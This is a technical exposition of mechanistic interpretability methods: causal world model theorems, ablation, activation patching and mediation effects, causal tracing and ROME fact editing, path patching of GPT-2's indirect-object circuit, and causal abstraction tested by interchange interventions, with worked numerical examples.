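Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give a much less trivial argument that some networks must contain a causal model of the world. They prove that any agent that copes with enough changes to its environment has learned such a model. An agent here is anything that makes a decision to score well on some measure, so a classifier counts. The changes are interventions such as fixing a variable or shifting its value, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has taken place but gets no retraining.

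The proof works by offering the agent different mixtures and watching for the point at which its decision flips. The drug example from earlier can illustrate this. Suppose a forecaster bets on whether a patient will survive, knowing only the following. With probability r, the patient is in a hospital that gives everyone the drug, and otherwise in one where everybody survives. Under do(drug) a quarter of patients survive, so the chance of survival is

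0.25r + (1 − r)

This drops below one half when r passes 2/3, so a good forecaster will switch to betting on death there. An observer who sees the switch can solve for P(survival | do(drug)) and get 0.25. If the first hospital instead gives nobody the drug, the switch comes at 5/6, which yields 0.40. A forecaster who relied on the records, where 74 per cent of treated patients survive, would never switch and would lose most bets at high values of r.

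Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all environments, enough tests of this kind recover the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for everything that influences the agent's score. The recovered model is exact if the agent always decides optimally. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the model is slightly wrong and may lack weak causal links. Their proof covers only decisions that don't change the relevant parts of the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the proof to decisions that do.

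These conditions are demanding, because the original theorem requires good decisions under interventions on every variable in the environment. A network that meets them must have the causal information. But the reconstruction uses only the agent's choices, and it produces a model of patients, not of the network's computation. Two networks that always choose alike yield the same causal model, so the theorem doesn't show whether either network contains that model, or in what form. A program that simply stored its switching points would pass the test without containing a variable for resistance to the disease. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy, its rule for choosing, "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that an observer could work out the causal model from the policy.

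A later theorem has the same limit. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the choices of an agent that can achieve long sequences of goals to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the agent is optimal on sequences of up to 51 goals, for example, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the true value. The researchers say that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. They also count it as an advantage that the method needs no access to activations, and this does help when auditing a system whose weights are private.

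*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to explaining the internal states. It proves that an agent that does well on average must distinguish in its memory between the situations that its tasks test it on. Under further assumptions, including that the agents' memories are minimal, any two near-optimal agents make the same distinctions "up to invertible recoding". An invertible recoding is any way of re-expressing the memory without losing information, so the theorem does not determine which neurons or directions carry which distinction.

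The XOR networks suggest that minimality matters a great deal. Both networks produce perfect outputs, but neither hidden layer is a recoding of the other. The counting network has the same hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the difference network has the same ones for (0, 0) and (1, 1). XOR only requires distinguishing inputs with output 0 from inputs with output 1, but each network also keeps a distinction that XOR doesn't require.

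### Getting at the internal states

To learn which variables a network uses, researchers can change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. Richens and Everitt describe an example with a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's activations and edited it to describe a different position. The model's predictions changed to suit the new position, even when that position was not in the training data. Neither a probe nor a record of the model's moves could have shown that the representation has this effect.

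Richens and colleagues worry that such experiments are circular as evidence for a world model, because they rely on the assumption that the agent responds sensibly to interventions, and responding sensibly already requires a causal model. This seems overstated. The Othello researchers measured whether the moves changed to match the intervention rather than assuming they would, and the result could have been negative.

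The alternative is to build the causal model into the network from the start, so that nobody has to search for its variables later. Strobel and colleagues mention this possibility, a "neural SCM", and point out that the network would have to be trained as one, so an ordinary pretrained predictor would not work.

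## Changing internal activations and measuring the effect

Setting h1 to zero in the counting network changed its output on (0, 1) from 1 to 0. Other values would have given different results. The result of such an experiment depends on the value the experimenter chooses and on what the rest of the network is computing at the time.

### Ablation

An ablation overwrites a component's activation to remove what it contributes on the current input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list three common replacements for f(x), the activation of a component on input x:

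- zero ablation uses 0
- mean ablation uses the average of f over a dataset
- resample ablation, which they call interchange ablation, uses f(x′), the activation on another input x′

In the counting network, with the input (0, 1), these replacements for h1 give:

| Replacement | Value of h1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| zero | 0 | 0 |
| mean over the four inputs | 1 | 1 |
| value on (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
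| value on (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| value on (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes h1 look essential for this input, but mean ablation makes it look irrelevant because the average of h1 happens to equal its value on this input.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value in most networks. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that later components may rely on an activation's average value as a constant. If an activation is always close to 5, setting it to zero may severely disrupt the output even though the activation carries almost no information about the input. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the dataset and removes only what varies, but the average may be a value that no input produces. A resampled value always comes from a real input, but it also carries information about that input.

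### Activation patching

Most work on activation patching studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token. Every layer adds to these vectors. Its attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's, and its feed-forward module (often called an MLP) processes each vector separately. At the end, the network computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities.

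*PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the Eiffel Tower prompt is the source and the Colosseum prompt is the base, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the source input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base input and record the output.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite one activation, such as a feed-forward module's output at one token, with the value saved from the source run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
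4. Compare the outputs of the last two runs.

A convenient measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If this difference rises, the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later layers used it. Researchers usually repeat the third step for every layer and token position to see where the effect is large.

Zero ablation would disturb everything the activation carries, including the language of the prompt and the fact that it asks for a place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching because the choice of prompts controls what changes. Copying the activation from "The Louvre is in" tests for information about the landmark, while copying it from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt tests for information about the language. Because patching changes only what differs between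 the two prompts, it can't find components that do the same thing on both, even if the model needs them.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching is an application of causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through a chosen variable, the mediator, from the part that doesn't. For example, a drug might act on a disease directly but also cause headaches. If patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, then aspirin is a mediator of the drug's effect.

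Let Y(x, H(x′)) stand for the outcome when the input is x and the mediator has the value it would take on the input x′. When the input changes from 0 to 1, the effects are

total effect = Y(1, H(1)) − Y(0, H(0))  
direct effect = Y(1, H(0)) − Y(0, H(0))  
indirect effect = Y(0, H(1)) − Y(0, H(0))

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the input changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had under the new input. In the aspirin example, Y(1, H(0)) is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

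Suppose a network computes h = 2x and y = 3h + x + x·h. There are four possible runs:

| Input x | Value of h | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, its own value | 0 |
| 1 | 2, its own value | 9 |
| 1 | 0, copied from the x = 0 run | 1 |
| 0 | 2, copied from the x = 1 run | 6 |

The total effect is 9, but the direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of 6 add up to only 7. The remaining 2 comes from the term x·h, which contributes nothing unless both x and h have changed.

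Patching h = 2 into the x = 0 run raises y by 6. Patching h = 0 into the x = 1 run lowers y from 9 to 1, a drop of 8. Both experiments swap the same two values of h, but each unit of h is worth 3 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 1. The difference between the results is the interaction:

Y(1, H(1)) − Y(1, H(0)) − Y(0, H(1)) + Y(0, H(0)) = 9 − 1 − 6 + 0 = 2

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the two directions of patching always differ by this interaction term. The interaction can easily arise in a transformer because each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so information can always bypass any one component. The interaction would be zero if everything downstream were linear.

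The direction can change which components look important. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effect in each direction. On a task of matching verbs to subjects, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, the prompts differ more, and the correlation was 0.513 in a small version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and 0.10 in the largest version.

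Heimersheim and Nanda call a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour "clean" and one on which it doesn't "corrupted". Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it restores the behaviour, and noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether it breaks the behaviour. They give simple cases in which one of these directions misses a component. If the behaviour needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other is still clean. A report that h has "an effect of 6" or "no effect" is therefore incomplete without the direction. Naming the effect isn't enough, because "natural indirect effect" refers to the 6 in Pearl's usage but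 to the 8 in the convention that Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow.

Testing each component takes a separate run. Attribution patching approximates the results with less computation by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all the components. In the example, the estimate is exact (3 × 2 = 6 from x = 0, and 4 × 2 = 8 from x = 1) because y is a straight-line function of h for any fixed x. The estimate will be less accurate where that relationship is curved.

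### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The paper measured effects as proportional changes rather than differences, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

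For the indirect effect, they kept the sentence about the nurse and gave selected neurons the values they had in the sentence about the man. This corresponds to the 6 in the example above. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 sentences. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4 per cent of the neurons at the profession word was enough to match the effect of changing them all. More than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings (the initial vectors that represent the tokens) and the first layer.

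The neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons work synergistically. But some of this gap may come from how they measure effects. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so changes that add up in the logits multiply in the ratio. For example, ten neurons that each doubled the ratio would have separate effects of 1, adding up to 10, and a joint effect of 1,023.

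Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and transferred the resulting attention weights, which determine how much each head copies from each word, into the model's run on the original sentence. In GPT-2 small, transferring the weights of 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of transferring them all. The sum of the heads' separate effects was also close to their combined effect. The researchers attribute how little the heads interact to the small change in the prompt, a single pronoun.

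### Tracing facts, and editing them

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model recalls a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, creates the corrupted run without a second prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves every activation.
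2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the embeddings are still noisy, but the experimenter puts back the clean vector at one token and one layer. The indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle".

The experiment covered 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring a vector just before the answer also works, as expected, because earlier layers have already done the computing by then. The effect at the subject's name, in the middle of the network, was a new finding. Feed-forward modules accounted for most of it, with a peak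 effect of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers store facts about a subject. To test this, they developed ROME, a method that changes the weights of one such module so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary retraining of a single layer reached 99.6 per cent, so ROME's score is weaker evidence than it sounds that these modules store the facts.

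If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

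ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there may be little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, leaving more than 40 per cent unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

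Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information about the subject over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing measures where the information is during a normal run, whereas editing succeeds wherever a change to the weights can alter the answer, which may be almost anywhere.

Later work has mostly added to the doubts about using tracing to guide editing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the layer tracing identifies depends on the prompt's wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the peak was at layer 12, 16 or 20 across three phrasings, though the results tended to fall in a similar region.

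*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied tracing to LLaDA and Dream, two language models of a newer type that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. Two other methods of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method is unlikely to explain the difference. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers, while they compared individual facts.

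Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) does so for six models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) also starts from tracing, on Google's Gemma-2-2B, but then makes the same 1,000 edits in each of eight candidate ranges of layers to compare directly how well editing works in each. A test that takes less compute would be useful. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which uses human corrections of AI agents to decide where to edit, looked for a low-compute measurement that could predict whether a localised edit would beat training the model to imitate the corrections, but found none.

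Localisation works better when the goal is to remove a capability. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads that a capability depends on and removes the capability by ablating them. This success is less surprising because locating the heads and removing the capability both involve damaging the model.

### Path patching and a circuit in GPT-2

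Patching a component changes everything downstream of it, so it doesn't reveal which later components pass the effect on. Consider a network with a = x, b = 2a and y = a + b. Patching a = 1 into the x = 0 run raises y by 3, of which 1 reaches the output directly and 2 goes through b. Path patching separates these contributions. Wang and colleagues, who introduced it, choose a sending head and a receiver, which is either an input to other heads or the final vector that determines the logits. They then proceed as follows:

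1. Run the model on the original input and on a new input, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original input again, with the sender set to its value from the new input and all other heads frozen at their original values. Save what the receiver gets.
3. Run the original input once more, with only the receiver set to the saved value. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the change in the output.

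In the small example, with a as the sender and b as the receiver, the second step gives b = 2. The third step combines this with the original a = 0, so y rises by 2. If the output is the receiver instead, b stays frozen at 0 and y rises by 1.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and its logit was 3.56 higher on average. The new input was the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

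The researchers worked backwards from the output and found three heads in the last few layers with a strong direct effect in favour of the right name. These name mover heads copy the name they attend to, and most of their attention goes to "Mary". The researchers checked the copying by passing names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

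Path patching to the name movers then identified four heads that steer them away from "John". Earlier heads detect that "John" is repeated. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, which together find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

Another patching experiment tested what the four steering heads pass on. It could be the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues copied in these heads' outputs from sentences that reversed one or both signals:

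| Signal reversed | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|
| neither | 3.55 |
| the name | 1.77 |
| the position | −0.99 |
| both | −3.16 |

The position matters more. Reversing both signals made the model favour "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The circuit also suggested a way to make the model err. When the text mentioned Mary twice as well, repetition no longer singled out John, and the model favoured the wrong name in 23 per cent of sentences, up from 0.7 per cent. Mentioning John a third time instead did not increase errors, so the extra sentence alone did not cause them. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

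### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name to the output. The researchers selected eight of these heads and called them backup name movers.

They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later study that named the phenomenon the hydra effect and found that backup components compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a component that normally contributes 1 may show an effect of only 0.3. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant in the undamaged model.

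Patching in both directions can reveal some of this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers. Copying its clean activation into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest increase for any head. Copying its corrupted activation into the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest decrease. A researcher who ran only the second experiment might overlook one of the main parts of the circuit.

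The single-head scores don't show which heads replace which. To find out, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured the other heads again. One backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected if it takes over when the name movers are removed. But three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had about the same effect as before. They seem to work alongside the name movers all the time, so "backup" may be the wrong description. Testing every possible group of heads would settle such questions, but the number of groups doubles with each extra head.

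### The score of a circuit depends on the ablation

Researchers test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside their circuit with averages over sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. They left all the feed-forward modules in place, and the model could not do the task without them, so the circuit's 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

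Averages over the original sentences would have made the test too easy. Those sentences all repeat a name, so the averages would still have contained that information, and heads outside the circuit could have passed it on.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside the same circuit with values from individual three-name sentences instead of averages. The logit difference fell by 1.44, about three times as much as Wang and colleagues found. The replacement values may not explain the whole gap, because Vaidvanathan and colleagues also ablated the heads at every token position, whereas Wang and colleagues treated the same head at different positions as separate. The circuit's 87 per cent score is specific to one ablation method.

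The result also depends on what else the experimenter has ablated. Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help the model while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone, so replacing them as well partly restores the logit difference.

A high faithfulness score also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, and it was about as faithful as the full circuit. They therefore added a stricter test, which checks whether the circuit and the whole model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The full circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the worst case found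 sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference.

### Patching in image classifiers

The same experiments work on images, with image locations in place of tokens. Cirillo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens, to recognise sounds from spectrograms (pictures of a sound's frequencies over time). They tested a single pair of sounds, copying the output of the first feed-forward module from a run on a vacuum cleaner recording into a run on a rain recording. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed to "vacuum cleaner". Patching the second or third module also changed the prediction, but patching any later one did not.

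Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, looked at why the depth matters. They used pictures of birds in which the background, land or water, usually matches the type of bird, and pictures of cars with similar clues in the surroundings. Classifiers learn to use such clues. For each picture, they made a version without the clue and ran both through the network. At each layer in turn, they copied the activations at the clue's location from the altered picture into the run on the original. They then calculated how much of the clue's effect this removed:

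share removed = (original logit − patched logit) / (original logit − logit without the clue)

The logits are for the class the network originally predicted. A share of 1 means the patch has the same effect as removing the clue from the picture, and 0 means it has no effect.

In early layers, the patch removed most of the effect. In 86 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the network and the dataset, the share of the effect it removed fell to a low level in later layers and stayed there. The fall usually came between 57 and 66 per cent of the way through the network, both in a vision transformer and in ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier. By then, the clue's influence had spread to activations at other locations. A researcher who patched the background only in a late layer would find almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the background.

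## Testing whether a network carries out a stated algorithm

A patching experiment shows whether an activation affects the output. Someone who claims to know which algorithm a network follows should be able to go further and predict the result of each patch before running it. Take the counting network from earlier and the algorithm

B ← x1 AND x2  
y ← x1 + x2 − 2B

Suppose we claim that h2 corresponds to B. To test this, we run the network on the base input (0, 1) but set h2 to 1, its value on the source input (1, 1). The output changes from 1 to 1 − 2·1 = −1. We then do the same with the algorithm. B is also 1 on the source input, so y = 0 + 1 − 2·1 = −1.

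This is an interchange intervention, in which a variable takes, during the run on one input (the base), the value it has on another (the source). The network and the algorithm agree on all 16 combinations of base and source. The algorithm even correctly predicts an output of −1, which no ordinary input produces because XOR never returns it. Agreement on only the four rows of the truth table would be much weaker evidence, since the difference network matches those too.

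Causal abstraction, mentioned earlier as a standard for true explanations, makes this kind of agreement precise.

### Where the definition comes from

Philosophers asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation long before anyone could patch a neural network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that early answers required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which their steps matched. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by dividing the system into parts and requiring the causal relations among them to match those in the computation. The paper proposes causal abstraction as a precise version of Chalmers's requirement.

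The mathematics comes from causal inference. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined an exact transformation between two causal models of the same situation, such as one of the bits in a computer's memory and one of the program it is running. It needs two translations. The first, τ, turns states of the detailed model L into states of the simple model H. The second, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers,

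τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

We can intervene on the detailed model and translate the result into a state of the simple model, or translate the intervention and apply it to the simple model directly. Both methods must give the same state.

This definition lets a single variable of H depend on everything in L. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced constructive abstraction, in which each variable of H has its own group of variables in L. They also gave examples of exact transformations that fail this stricter condition. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues adapt the definition to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the journal version of their 2023 paper. L is the network's computation graph and H is the hypothesised algorithm. They omit probability because they treat networks as deterministic.

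### Matching units to variables

A researcher with an algorithm in mind also has to say where in the network its variables are. An alignment does this with

- a division of the network's units into groups that do not overlap, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a group of leftover units that the algorithm ignores
- for each variable, a function that turns the activations of its group into a value of that variable

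The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the equation above holds for every intervention that sets one or more whole groups to activations that these functions can translate.

Geiger and colleagues obtain the functions for internal variables by running each input through both the network and the algorithm, then labelling each group's activations with the value of the corresponding variable in the algorithm. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values, the alignment fails before any intervention. This rules out aligning B with the hidden layer of the difference network, which has the same activations on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

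The tests use only activation values from real runs of the network, because activations that no input produces get no label. This avoids the arbitrary values used in zero ablation.

### Dropping variables, merging variables, merging values

Three operations are enough to make up any alignment. Geiger and colleagues illustrate them with a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)  
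Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)  
Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)  
Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

Y1 and Y2 are the same as the hidden units of the difference network, and add up to the distance between the two numbers. On (3, 5), the three units are 0, 2 and 8, so Z is 5. The operations then simplify the network step by step:

1. *Dropping a variable* (marginalisation) removes Y3 and connects its causes directly to its effects. The output becomes Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + x1 + x2).
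2. *Merging variables* turns Y1 and Y2 into one variable, Y*, whose value is the pair (Y1, Y2).
3. *Merging values* ignores some of the distinctions between those pairs. The paper keeps only whether x1 is at least as large as x2. Y* is 1 if it is and 0 if not, and Z is x1 or x2 accordingly.

This leaves a natural algorithm, which checks which number is larger and outputs it. The algorithm is correct on every input, and the paper presents it as a constructive abstraction of the network. But it fails an interchange intervention with (3, 5) as the base and (7, 1) as the source. On the source, Y1 is 6 and Y2 is 0. With these values substituted into the base run, the network returns ½(6 + 0 + 8) = 7. The algorithm's Y* is 1 on the source, so the same kind of substitution makes the algorithm return the first number of the base, which is 3.

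The third operation went too far, because the network uses the size of the difference as well as its direction. It would have been safe to merge (6, 0) with (0, 6), since both add 3 to the output. That gives a different algorithm:

D ← |x1 − x2|  
Z ← ½(x1 + x2 + D)

On the same test, the second algorithm returns ½(3 + 5 + 6) = 7, as the network does. Both algorithms compute the maximum, but only the second describes how this network does it.

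Philosophers of causation also ask how far to merge values. Geiger and colleagues borrow Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson target, naming crimson as the cause would be misleading, because it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Crimson and scarlet can be merged into "red" because swapping one for the other doesn't change whether the bird pecks.

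A system can have several correct abstractions at different levels of detail. The paper also gives the example of bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items and swapping those in the wrong order. Dropping the comparisons leaves a model in which each pass through the list is a single step. Merging all the passes and keeping only the final value in each position leaves a model that maps an unsorted list to a sorted one.

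### The hierarchical equality task

The standard example of a successful test is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input consists of two pairs of objects, here triangles, squares and pentagons. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. For example, (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) is True and (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) is False. The obvious algorithm has the shape of a tree:

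Y1 ← (X1 = X2)  
Y2 ← (X3 = X4)  
Z ← (Y1 = Y2)

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to carry it out. Two numbers stand for each shape: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. With the weights that Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a companion notebook, gives for it, the network works as follows:

1. The first hidden layer has eight units. Four of them compare the first two objects, with ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) for each of the two numbers. The other four compare the last two objects. If a pair matches, its four units are all zero.
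2. The second hidden layer adds up the first four units to get p, the total difference within the first pair, and the other four to get q. It also computes ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p), which add up to |p − q|.
3. The score for "False" is |p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q), where ε is one millionth. The score for "True" is a constant just above zero. The higher score wins.

If both pairs match, p and q are zero, so the score for "False" is zero and "True" scores higher. If only the first pair matches, the score for "False" is εq, which is tiny but larger than the constant, so "False" scores higher. If neither pair matches, the score for "False" is well below zero, so "True" scores higher.

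The alignment assigns the first four hidden units to Y1 and the other four to Y2, and drops the second hidden layer. For the interchange intervention, the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle):

| Run | p | q | Score for "False" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 0 | 1.617 | 0.0000016 | False |
| source | 1.581 | 0 | 0.0000016 | False |
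| base, with Y2's units from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| base, with Y1's units from the source | 1.581 | 1.617 | −3.162 | True |

The third row is the paper's example. In the algorithm, Y1 is True on the base and Y2 is True on the source, so the answer is True, although the correct answer for both the base and the source is False. If Y2's units only carried the source's final answer, copying them would have left the output at False. The fourth row also agrees with the algorithm, which compares False with False and returns True.

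Three shapes in four positions give 3⁴ = 81 inputs. A base and one source give 81² = 6,561 interventions on either Y1 or Y2. Intervening on both, with a separate source for each, gives 81³ = 531,441 interventions. The network's output matches the algorithm's in all of them. Geiger checked a random sample of 2,048 interventions, using 20 objects instead of three shapes, and found no failures. The outputs match because the score formula makes the output depend only on whether p and q are zero, so all the non-zero values can safely be merged into one. The same kind of merge failed in the maximum network, where the size of the difference affected the output.

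### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom pass every test, so researchers report the share that they pass. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over N interventions is

IIA = (1/N) · Σ 1[output(L with i) = output(H with ω(i))]

where 1[…] is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 if they don't. (The network's output first has to be translated into the algorithm's terms, for instance from two scores into True or False.) If the base and the source are always the same input, nothing changes, and IIA is just the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

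IIA measures only whether outputs match, so it is less strict than the full definition, which also requires the algorithm's internal variables to have the right values after each intervention. This makes no difference in the equality task, because no other variable lies between Y1 or Y2 and the output. But in an algorithm with more steps, an intervention on an early variable could give a later one the wrong value without changing the output.

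A score of 0.9 means that the algorithm mispredicted the output one time in ten. This could be because the algorithm is wrong about some kinds of input, the alignment missed a unit, or the network makes mistakes on the task itself.

A useless alignment can also score above zero. Suppose someone aligns Y1 with four units that never affect the output. Copying their values leaves the base answer unchanged, which is what the algorithm predicts whenever Y1 is the same on both inputs. A pair of random shapes matches one time in three, so Y1 is the same in (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 of cases, and the useless alignment scores 0.56. If the researcher samples only cases in which the algorithm's answer should change, the same alignment scores 0.

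The sample can change the verdict on a wrong algorithm just as much. Let the inputs to the maximum network be 1 or 2, and test the algorithm that picks the larger number, with Y1 and Y2 aligned to its choice:

| Interventions in the sample | Agreements | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| source identical to base | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| base and source each contain two equal numbers | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| base and source each contain two different numbers | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
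| all combinations | 6 of 16 | 0.38 |
| source different from base | 2 of 12 | 0.17 |

The algorithm that uses D scores 1 in every row.

Sometimes the inputs that would show a stated algorithm is wrong are missing from the data. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a causal model with two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1. A simpler model gives the right result for both pairs but the wrong one for (1, 0). The post rejects the argument that the simpler model is a valid abstraction as long as (1, 0) never occurs, because the aim is to understand the algorithm and use that understanding to predict behaviour. The argument would be reasonable if (1, 0) were impossible, but its absence from a dataset doesn't show that.

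An average can also hide a rare but serious failure. Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern therefore measured the largest error over all interventions. In their general definition, Geiger and colleagues allow either approach by letting the researcher choose how to measure the distance between two states, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarise the distances. They suggest that safety may require perfect agreement on some kinds of input, while a looser fit is acceptable on others.

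### Patching, mediation and causal scrubbing

Most of the experiments described earlier test causal models too, but very small ones:

| Experiment | Causal model |
|---|---|
| comparing outputs only | input → output |
| mediation analysis | input → mediator → output |
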